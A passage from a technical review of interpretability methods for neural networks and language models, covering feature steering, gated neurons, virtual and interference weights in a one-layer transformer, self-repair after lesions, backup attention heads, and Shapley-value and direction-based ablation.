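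Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of words from a feature's list that appeared in the generated text, from 0.5–0.6 per passage to 1.1–1.4. This increase is nearly guaranteed by definition, since the output score already measures whether amplifying a feature makes the words on its list more likely. AxBench, a public test that scores steered text on whether it includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions, provides more independent evidence. The table gives the results for two layers of Gemma-2 9B.

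| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, as Arad and colleagues measured them | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Part of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues claim comes from their higher starting point. The filter raised the score over their own unfiltered results by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. It also removes the concepts whose features are hardest to steer with, so the filtered scores cover an easier set. The results still support choosing features by their effects rather than by what activates them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing the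 features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to produce that behaviour.

### Incoming and outgoing weights together

Most recent language models use gated neurons, which make votes harder to read. A gated neuron has two sets of incoming weights, and its activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = Swish(gate total) × input total

Swish is a smooth version of the ReLU. The gate total mainly determines whether the neuron is active, while the input total can be positive or negative, so the neuron can either add its outgoing weights to the running state or subtract them. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing the signs of both the input weights and the outgoing weights leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. This reversal also turns every vote for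 a word into a vote against it, so the sign of a gated neuron's vote can be interpreted only together with the sign of its activation.

Gerstner and Schütze compare a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights using their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If a neuron detects that the running state favours the word "review" and its outgoing weights point in the same direction, it strengthens that prediction, which they call enrichment. If its outgoing weights point in the opposite direction, it weakens the prediction, which they call depletion. In all 12 models they examined, the median similarity was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. The method needs no text, but it only classifies what a neuron can do, without measuring how much it does.

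When a gate is only slightly closed, Swish turns its slightly negative total into a small negative number instead of zero, which reverses the neuron's usual effect. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) finds that these small activations can add up. Late in the training of TinyLlama-1.1B, each layer partly cancelled what the previous layer had added, and neurons with closed gates did nearly all of this cancelling (0.153 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.007 for neurons with open gates). An experimenter who looked only at strongly active neurons would have missed the cause.

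Outgoing weights can also fail to distinguish neurons. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a group of neurons that are active on 79–91% of the words in a text, and an "exception" neuron that is active in different contexts. The exception neuron's outgoing weights have a similarity of 0.838 to the group's average, so it promotes much the same words as the group. *Darkness Visible* concludes that the difference between them is when they are active.

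*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method for interpreting neurons whose scores across the vocabulary show no clear pattern. ROTATE searches for directions close to a neuron's weights that have strong scores for a few words and almost none for the rest. After finding one such direction, called a channel, it excludes the words responsible and searches again, up to 50 times. It works on both incoming and outgoing weights and requires no text.

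The channels seem to correspond to separate parts of what the neuron does. Avrahamy and colleagues first removed channels from the gate weights. Removing the channel that best matched an input reduced the neuron's activation on that input towards zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. For the outgoing weights, they fed the weights to the model and had it describe them. Removing a channel made its words 87–90% less frequent in the descriptions, while removing a different channel made them 14–24% more frequent. This second test shows what the weights contain, but not what the neuron contributes when the model processes normal text.

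ROTATE combines the channels of a neuron's two sets of incoming weights into a description of the neuron. A language model judged whether this description or one based on activating texts better explained why the neuron was active on a given text. On moderately activating texts, the ROTATE descriptions won 63–69% of comparisons with the strongest rival. On the texts that activated the neurons most, they nearly tied with a simpler rival that combined activating texts with votes. Descriptions based on extreme activations probably miss what a neuron does at ordinary activation levels.

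This success did not come from the weights alone. The search for channels used no text, but the language model that described each channel saw both the channel's words and the texts that matched it best. The main tests of single channels also focused on two layers in each of two models, although a broader check found that ROTATE beat chance in early, middle and late layers of both. It may still be possible to describe a neuron with many roles, but an accurate description may have to list dozens of them.

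## A one-layer transformer read from its weights

A neuron's votes are virtual weights between that neuron and the words of the vocabulary. One can also calculate virtual weights between other parts of a language model, and so write the whole model as a list of direct effects that would hold for every text. If weights alone determined importance, the important effects should stand out by their size.

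*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) gives this list for a model small enough to make it feasible. The size of a weight was an unreliable guide to its importance, because some of the largest weights favour words that never occur in the contexts where those weights act.

### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

The model has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 feed-forward neurons, and its running state is 256 numbers. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) and reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The team trained it on about 98 million tokens of text, mostly English and computer code. They left out the usual normalisation, which entropy neurons rely on, so every virtual weight is a fixed product of the model's matrices.

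Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the team described the feed-forward layer with a transcoder rather than neuron by neuron. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to predict the layer's output from its input, using only a few of its features at a time, here out of 4,096. The team added the transcoder's error back to the logits, so the rewritten model makes the same predictions as the original.

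The virtual weights fall into six families. The table gives the number in each, which follows from the model's dimensions.

| From | To | Route | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Logits | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Features | Logits | Direct | 16.8 million |
| Tokens and positions | Logits | Through an attention head | 83.9 million |
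| Tokens and positions | Features | Through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions | Other tokens and positions | Setting how much attention one pays to the other | 104.9 million |

The virtual weights number about 331 million, but all of them are products of the original 2.9 million weights, so training cannot set them individually. Shrinking one unwanted virtual weight by changing one of the 256 numbers that represent a token also changes that token's weights to thousands of other logits and features.

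### Superposition and interference

A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Some feature directions must then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps with it, which is called interference. Like the code for a dot's position, superposition works best when few things are present at once.

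Suppose a network has to copy three features through a layer that holds only two numbers. It can represent them as three directions in a plane, 120° apart. The virtual weight from each feature to its own copy is then 1, and the weight to each of the other two copies is −0.5, the cosine of 120°. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the copies receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the output matches the input exactly. If the first two features are both active with a value of 1, the copies receive 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and each active feature loses half its value.

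Six of the nine virtual weights in this example do nothing for the task and exist because the layer is too narrow. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied such interference weights in small networks where they knew which connections the task required. When they trained a network twice from different random starting points, the required weights were large and positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version that compressed 128 features into 16 numbers, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so deleting the small weights would not have separated them. Olah and colleagues called these results preliminary.

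Nobody has a list of required connections for a real language model, so Turner and colleagues define an interference weight as a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The analysis uses two measures. The first, a weight's effectiveness, estimates how much the output probabilities would change, on average over ordinary text, if the weight were removed. At each token, one calculates how much the weight adds to each logit, then takes the variance of these amounts, counting each logit in proportion to the probability the model gives it. Effectiveness is half this variance, averaged over the text. A weight that adds the same amount to every logit has an effectiveness of zero, which is correct because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

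For a weight *w* that leads to a single logit, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ × *w*² × the mean of *s*²*p*(1 − *p*)

Here *s* is the activation of the weight's source and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the target token. The *w*²*s*² part is the squared contribution, which also appears in the zero-lesion formula. The new part, *p*(1 − *p*), is largest when *p* is 50% and almost zero when *p* is near 0% or 100%. Since *p* depends on everything that feeds the logits, the measure also depends on the other paths through the model.

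Helpfulness is the average change in the model's loss when one removes the weight. The loss at each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. If removing the weight raises the loss, the weight was helpful, and if the loss falls, it was harmful. For a weight to a single logit, the change at one token is

ln(1 − *p*(1 − *e*^(−*sw*))), plus *sw* if the target is the correct token

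The first term is negative for a weight that raises the target's logit, because removing the weight leaves more probability for other tokens. The second term is the penalty for removing support for the target.

The table applies both formulas to three invented weights from the same source, which has an activation of 1.

| Target | Weight | Probability from the model | How often it is correct | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
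|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0.01% | never | 0.00045 | −0.0001 |
| Y | 1.5 | 20% | 20% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Z | 1.5 | 20% | 5% | 0.18 | −0.09 |

The weight to X is twice as large as the others but 400 times less effective, because the rest of the model already gives X almost no probability. The weights to Y and Z are equally large and equally effective, but the weight to Y helps while the weight to Z harms, because the model gives Z far too much probability. We can therefore use effectiveness to find weights that do nothing, but not to distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones.

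The team calculated effectiveness for every virtual weight, over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes little compute to calculate only for weights that lead to the logits. For the rest, the model has to be run with the weight removed, over a lot of text, because a typical weight helps at some tokens and harms at others. The team therefore measured helpfulness for the weights in a few worked examples and for random samples from the whole model.

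### A weight towards a word that never comes

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", a neurotransmitter whose name appears in capitals in the titles of some academic papers. To finish the word, it must predict "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to the logits. The direct path from the current token and its position most strongly boosts "Mrs", the attention path "ely", and the feed-forward path "ATION". Only "E" gets a fairly strong boost from all three.

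The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is the one that raises "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. It does little damage, because other paths lower the logit for "utions" enough to keep that token's probability small. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

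When the team sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place. "T" ranked first, and it follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top entries were also plausible continuations in capitals, and the order of the top weights largely matched their order by helpfulness.

The weights from "IN" to "utions" and "E" both multiply an activation of 1 whenever "IN" is the current token, so the source's activity cannot explain why one weight matters and the other doesn't. The difference lies in the targets. This qualifies a conclusion from the pruning experiments, that the outgoing weights alone identify a unit's most important connections. Those weights identify which logits the unit changes most, but how much the probabilities change also depends on what the other paths contribute to those logits.

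The weights from "IN" also vary much more in effectiveness than in size. The median size is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is about one ten-thousandth of the highest.

### Three features

Large virtual weights sometimes do help to interpret a feature. For example, one feature is active on Chinese text. Its largest positive weights raise the logits of the East Asian full stop and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters (each character is stored as several bytes, and this small vocabulary has tokens for single bytes). Its strongest negative weights lower the logits of "European" and "fran". Sorting the weights by effectiveness rather than size leaves the top of the list almost unchanged.

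Another feature is active mainly at the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness ranks these weights lower. But some of the feature's more effective weights are still harmful, and they are mixed in with helpful ones of similar effectiveness.

A third feature is active on line breaks in computer code, mostly in repeated blocks of declarations. Its incoming weights are misleading about the cause. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, while the weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. But each position affects the feature both directly and through attention, and these two inputs nearly cancel. Their sum is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to become active.

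The feature becomes active when attention finds earlier tokens typical of code, such as "public". Spaces and other blank tokens receive about as much attention input as line breaks do, but they have strong negative weights to the feature, which raise the amount of input required and keep them from activating it. Sorting by effectiveness or helpfulness puts these negative weights and the line-break token at the top. The position weights rank lower, probably in part because each position occurs only once in every 1,024 tokens.

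Ameisen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Circuit Tracing* that keeping only the weights between features that are active together discards the negative weights through which one feature keeps another inactive. Turner and colleagues avoided this by calculating what each target feature's activation would have been without the weight, even where the feature was inactive.

### How many weights matter

To see whether the examples were typical, the team measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and those at the top were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. By contrast, helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range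 of weight sizes.

Training explains this pattern fairly well. A harmful weight with a large effect on the output raises the loss noticeably, so training pushes it strongly toward a better value. A weight like the one from "IN" to "utions" raises the loss very little, and correcting it would disturb the many other virtual weights that share its parameters.

The team also deleted virtual weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the lowest, and measured the loss on new text. The intact model's loss was 3.38 nats. Deleting 45% of the weights raised it by 0.0001, deleting 70% by 0.01, and deleting 85% by 0.07. An increase of 0.07 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 7%. Deleting weights in order of size raised the loss far more at every level. The only family of weights for which this did not hold was the negative weights from features to logits.

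No edit to the original model's parameters can remove a single virtual weight, so these deletions test which weights a description of the model could leave out. Deleting 85% of the virtual weights still left about 50 million, many times the number of parameters in the original model. Deleting 99% left roughly as many virtual weights as parameters, but it seriously damaged the model's predictions.

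A better measure might not shorten the list much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but the share that was reliably helpful was still in the tens of percent.

Most of those weights help very little, though. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit, and that 13.6% provide 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, so they could be wrong if weights compensate for or depend on one another. They also require measuring how much every weight helps, which takes a lot of computation even in a model this small.

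One reason for so many slightly helpful weights may be that overlap between features can be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that their interference strengthens the signal. Turner and colleagues attribute these weights mainly to the choice of units. A rule such as "a token that ends a word makes tokens that begin a word more likely" would need only one weight between two suitable features, but it needs a huge number between individual tokens.

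### Objections and larger models

Conditions in the study were unusually favourable for reading weights, because the model had one layer and no normalisation, and its direct effects could be listed exactly. In a deeper model, a weight's effect passes through more layers before reaching the output, and more paths contribute to that output. Consistent with this, Ameisen and colleagues found by tracing circuits in larger models that a feature's influence through all paths predicted the effect of removing it much better than its direct effect or the size of its activation did.

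The transcoder is a weaker part of the evidence. Several of its features respond to unrelated things, and neither measure covers its reconstruction error. Some of the confusing weights to and from features may therefore be the result of badly chosen features. Badly chosen features cannot explain the weight from "IN" to "utions", which connects two tokens without using the transcoder. Training also ended while the loss was still falling, and a longer run might have corrected some of the harmful weights.

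Both measures depend on the text as well as the weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) raises this as an objection to an earlier score from the same group, which adjusts virtual weights according to how often features are active together. The score can differ greatly from the weights and changes with the dataset, so it no longer describes the weights alone. The same is true of effectiveness. This is no drawback if we only want to know what the model does on ordinary text, but a weight that does nothing there may matter on unusual input. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

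Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Matryoshka Attribution* that removing one weight at a time ignores how weights interact when several are removed together. They rebuilt the 128-feature network of Olah and colleagues and trained a score for each virtual weight. At each training step, they kept a random number of the highest-scoring weights, largely suppressed the rest, and adjusted the scores to reduce the loss.

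These scores identified the required weights far better than size or the earlier scores based on joint activity did. With the best version, keeping only the top weights gave a lower loss than the intact network, so deleting interference improved the network. The learned scores also agreed closely with the effects of removing single weights, which suggests that interactions were a modest problem in this network. Arora and colleagues trained the scores to reduce the loss and then judged them partly by the loss, which favours their method. They did not try the method on the virtual weights of the one-layer transformer.

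Some researchers still hope to read networks directly from their weights. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses the weights of transcoders that span several layers to describe how concepts interact in image models, because these weights stay the same for every input. But the weight from "IN" to "utions" is also constant, so constancy does not show that a connection matters.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) instead splits a model's matrices into components that each read one direction and write another. It scores the connection between two components by how closely the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads, multiplied by how strongly the two are active together on real data. So the method takes its units from the weights but still uses activity to decide which connections to study. Turner and colleagues expect virtual weights between such components to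 suffer from similar interference.

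## When one lesion shows nothing: redundancy, self-repair and lesions of many units

A unit can contribute a lot to the output and still have almost no lesion effect, sometimes because other units carry the same information. In the three-unit network with a duplicated unit, the scores still showed what each copy did, but in language models the scores can mislead too. After a lesion, later parts of the network receive a different input, and their outputs often change in ways that restore some of the lost score, an effect called self-repair.

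### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a language model with about 7 billion weights and 32 layers. They gave it prompts about facts it knew, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They lesioned one attention or feed-forward layer at a time by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, calculated the same way as a neuron's direct effect on a word. The total effect is the change in that logit after a lesion, once the later layers have recomputed their outputs. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect, even though a lesion also deprives later layers of information, which one would expect to make the total effect at least as large.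 The two were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

Two changes in the later layers explained the gap. When McGrath and colleagues lesioned attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the lesion.

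The table illustrates the two mechanisms with invented numbers. In both cases, the lesioned part had been adding 2 to the logit.

| Mechanism | Later part adds, before the lesion | Later part adds, after the lesion | Logit before | Logit after | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Reduced opposition | −1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The lesion lowers the logit by 0.6 either way, so we can't tell from that drop whether the later part is acting as a backup or opposing less. We can tell only by looking at what the later part was doing in the intact network.

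*The Hydra Effect* reports that, over 1,209 prompts, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit after lesions in the middle layers. The compensation was most regular at layer 23, where the lesioned layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the later layers' response. Almost all of the response to that lesion came from feed-forward layers that lowered the answer's logit by less than they had before the lesion.

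### Where the compensation comes from

The Hydra study found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. Dropout had been an early candidate for the cause, since it might train a network to work without some of its units.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes, running on ordinary text, and found self-repair. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. The amount restored varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it was more than the head had contributed, so the correct word's logit was higher without the head.

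Part of the repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a head, like removing an entropy neuron, usually shrinks the running state, so the normalisation enlarges the remaining contributions. On average this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as only a rough guide. No other component takes over the head's function in this case. Rushing and Nanda warn that other apparent self-repair may also be a side effect of putting the model into a state that no real input produces.

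Another part of the self-repair came from neurons that lowered the correct word's logit less after the lesion than before. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive at more than 16% of the words tested.

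A lesion compares only two states, so it cannot show whether such a neuron switches on at some level of damage or always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad and colleagues tested this with their pairs of true and false statements. They moved the activations of the main neurons step by step from their values on one statement to their values on its opposite. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and similar components supported the model's verdict. Its effect was close to a straight line:

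effect = baseline + *γλ*

Here *λ* is 1 in the intact network, 0 halfway between the two statements and −1 at the opposite statement's value. If *γ* is negative, the component supports the verdict more, or opposes it less, as the main signal weakens. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the effects at two doses in between fairly well. On this account, the lesion weakens the signal from the main neurons, and the opposing components respond to that signal in the same way as before, without anything in the network detecting the damage.

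Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the size of *γ* from the weights. *γ* tended to be larger when the main neuron's outgoing weights aligned with the later component's incoming weights, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The main neuron's outgoing weights may therefore influence how much later components compensate for its loss, as well as what it adds directly. However, the same alignment predicted the components' effects in the intact model about as well, so it may only identify the components with the largest effects.

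Layers often oppose each other even without a lesion. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the running state with what the previous layer added. In five of seven model families, the two contributions pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern developed during training, and each layer adjusted the strength of its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. Lesioning a layer would remove its output, so the next layer would have less to correct, which would look like self-repair. But GPT-2 models lack this pattern and still repair themselves, so it cannot be the only cause.

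The amount of repair also depends on the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same kind of sentences about Mary and John as Li and Janson, here with "Mary" as the right answer. They removed attention heads that retrieve the right name and split the response exactly into its parts:

lost lead = contribution removed − reduced suppression − net response of other components − change in normalisation

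The lead is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppressor heads lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. After a lesion of ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the model's response restored 0.97 logits of the lead. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32, other components for 0.51 and normalisation for 0.14. The 0.51 need not come from backups, because it includes any drop in opposition to the lead from components that the team had not classed as suppressors.

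Gupta and colleagues then compared models from one family, trained on the same text, at the point where the lesion had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Restored by the rest of the network | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Lead lost | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model | about 1.1 | about 0.2 |

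An experimenter who measured only the lead would conclude that these heads do nothing useful in the small model and a good deal in the large one. Yet the contribution removed was the same in both, and the results differed because the small model had much more suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models first favour the right name too strongly and then correct this in later layers. Models saved during training fit this explanation but do not prove it. The 70% from the Hydra study therefore does not hold for all language models, though that study also lesioned whole layers and used a different task.

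### Backups that single lesions miss

Rushing and Nanda propose that heads at several depths can do the same job, and that each does it only if no earlier head has. Removing an early head would then leave the job to a later one. When they gave later "backup" heads the running state that the main heads normally receive, the backups did the main heads' job. Heads with more basic functions, such as attending to the previous word, did not seem to have backups.

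A small invented network shows why backups are hard to find. Unit P has an activation of 1. Unit Q passes 1 − 2P through a ReLU, so it is 0 while P is active and 1 if P is lesioned. Unit N always receives a total input of −1, so it stays at 0. Each unit connects to the score with a weight of 1.

| Units set to zero | Activation of P | Activation of Q | Activation of N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
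| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| N | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P and N | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No single lesion changes the score. Q is a backup for P, while N is useless, but in the intact network Q and N have the same activation, outgoing weight and lesion effect. They differ in Q's incoming weight from P. Multiplying activation by outgoing weight predicts immediate effects well, but it gives zero for both units.

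*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a unit's activation, gradient and single-lesion effect in the intact network can all fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. The main example is GPT-2-small on the task with Mary and John. The right name leads by 2.57 logits, and removing the three main heads that supply that name changes the lead by only 0.28. Removing those heads together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual lesion effects.

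To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's lesion effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The method worked only when they removed the right heads first. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, known backups ranked higher only 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) likewise reports that compensation in an image model depends on what the lesioned block computed, not on the size of the disturbance. To use Gong's method, researchers must already know which components to remove first.

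### Lesions in every combination

Testing all combinations of lesions avoids having to choose which unit to lesion first. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in game theory to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members, then summarizes each unit's contribution as a single number. To calculate it, one starts with every unit lesioned, restores the units one at a time, and records how much each adds to the score. A unit's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders of restoration.

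In the small network above, whichever of P and Q returns first adds 1, and the other adds nothing. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 0.5, and N has a value of 0. The values add up to the intact network's score of 1. This is an improvement on single lesions, which gave all three units zero. But a Shapley value of 0.5 is ambiguous, because two independent units that each add 0.5 would have the same values, even though removing either of them would lower the score. The method also requires many lesions, since 20 units have over a million combinations.

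In *When Neural Activity Fails to Reveal Causal Contributions* (2023), Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues used Shapley values to test whether a unit's contribution can be inferred from its activity. The journal version is *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024). They first fed 30 sine waves, representing the activity of 30 units, into one artificial neuron. When the neuron added the waves together, each unit's contribution at each moment equalled its activity, and when it doubled the sum, every contribution doubled. When it applied tanh to the sum, the relation between activity and contribution became complicated.

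For example, if two units each have an outgoing weight of 1, the output could be the tanh of their summed activations. When both activations are 1, the output is tanh(2) = 0.96, and each unit has a Shapley value of 0.48. When one is 1 and the other is −1, the output is 0, and their Shapley values are 0.76 and −0.76. The unit that stays at 1 has the same outgoing weight in both cases, but its contribution depends on the other unit's activation.

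Fakhar and colleagues then trained a small recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another, to continue a chaotic series of numbers. They lesioned the units in many combinations and found that the units' activity over time differed considerably from their contributions to the output. Activity is therefore an incomplete guide to contribution, but still a relevant one. Doubling the total, for example, is the same as giving every unit an outgoing weight of 2, and activity then still shows exactly how each contribution rises and falls. Fakhar and colleagues also cite work by Tremblay and colleagues, who could decode a task from areas of monkeys' brains that did not contribute to performing it. This is more direct evidence than the tree-cell recordings could provide.

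In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) measured how a unit's activation relates to its importance in a network that had learned facts about 350 animals. The network receives an animal and one of 36 classes of feature, and must list the animal's features in that class. One layer represents the requested class, using activations between 0 and 1. In ten trained copies of the network, Nam and colleagues set every combination of this layer's units to zero and measured accuracy.

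A normal lesion experiment measures how well the network performs without a unit. Nam and colleagues instead used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a unit is to be intact, given that the network performs well. They weighted each combination by the odds of a correct answer, which are the accuracy divided by one minus the accuracy. Suppose a network is 95% accurate with a certain unit and 50% accurate without it. The odds are 19 and 1, so the probability *q* that the unit is intact is 19/20, or 0.95. The unit's importance is

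importance = 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

This gives 0.71 for the unit in the example and 0 for a unit whose removal makes no difference (*q* = 0.5). A harmful unit with *q* = 0.05 also gets 0.71, so the measure shows how much a unit matters but not whether it helps.

Units' importance had a correlation of 0.661 with their activation, but many highly active units had little importance. These units are more informative than the correlation, because some correlation is expected when a lesion sets a unit's activation to zero. Redundancy probably explains few of them, since dependencies between units accounted for only 4.62% of the uncertainty about which combinations work. More likely, they had small outgoing weights or affected features that the task did not require.

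### Removing a direction instead of a unit

Testing combinations of units becomes impractical when thousands of units share a piece of information. An alternative is to remove the information from the layer's output, whichever units put it there. If the information lies along one direction *d*, a list of numbers with a length of 1, one replaces the output *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

Suppose 100 units each add 0.1 along *d*. Removing one unit leaves 9.9 of the total of 10, while removing the direction leaves nothing.

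*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compares removing a single unit with removing a direction from a layer's output, in a language model with 125 million weights. Some of the model's feed-forward units compute explicit logical combinations, such as "A and not B", which makes a few of them easy to interpret. One unit in the first layer separates very common words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo". Removing it changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats. But removing the direction for the same distinction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

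Oskin concludes that many units carry each feature, so one unit's activity is good evidence that the network is using the feature even though the network doesn't need that unit. When Oskin removed the logical units from each layer separately, the increases in loss added up to about 3.5 nats. Removing them from all 12 layers at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, which also suggests redundancy.

The figure of 148 does not show how much more the direction matters than the unit, because it is a ratio to a random direction, while the result for the unit is an absolute change. The ratio may also be large only because a random direction contains so little of the layer's output. The output consists of 768 numbers, so a random direction contains on average 1/768 of its squared size. Any direction that contained a fifth of it would contain about 150 times as much, whatever it stood for. Oskin used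 random directions "of equal norm", which rules this out only if the norm refers to the amount removed. A more convincing comparison would use directions that have no clear meaning but along which the output varies just as much.

Researchers can reasonably interpret directions instead of units in the running state, where a neuron's outgoing weights are just one direction among many. Features in superposition cannot each have their own unit, and a direction can describe what many neurons add jointly. But this approach assumes that the network represents a feature by adding roughly the same direction each time, and that researchers can find that direction. A layer has a fixed set of units but unlimited directions, so a direction chosen to match a human category may reflect the researcher's interests more than how the network represents information.

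Removing a direction may also remove more than one feature. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, 120° apart, deleting the direction of one also deletes a quarter of the squared length of each of the others. Self-repair can occur with directions too. Ahmad and colleagues found opposing responses when they changed the signal along single directions. Patrawala and colleagues add that the next layer may partly cancel a direction in one layer's output, so its presence does not show that the network later uses it.

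The case for analysing individual units is stronger inside a hidden layer. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so an arbitrary mixture of units is not equivalent to a single unit. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing random directions from image classifiers harmed the worst-hit class less than removing single units did, which suggests that the units were more specialised than arbitrary mixtures of them.
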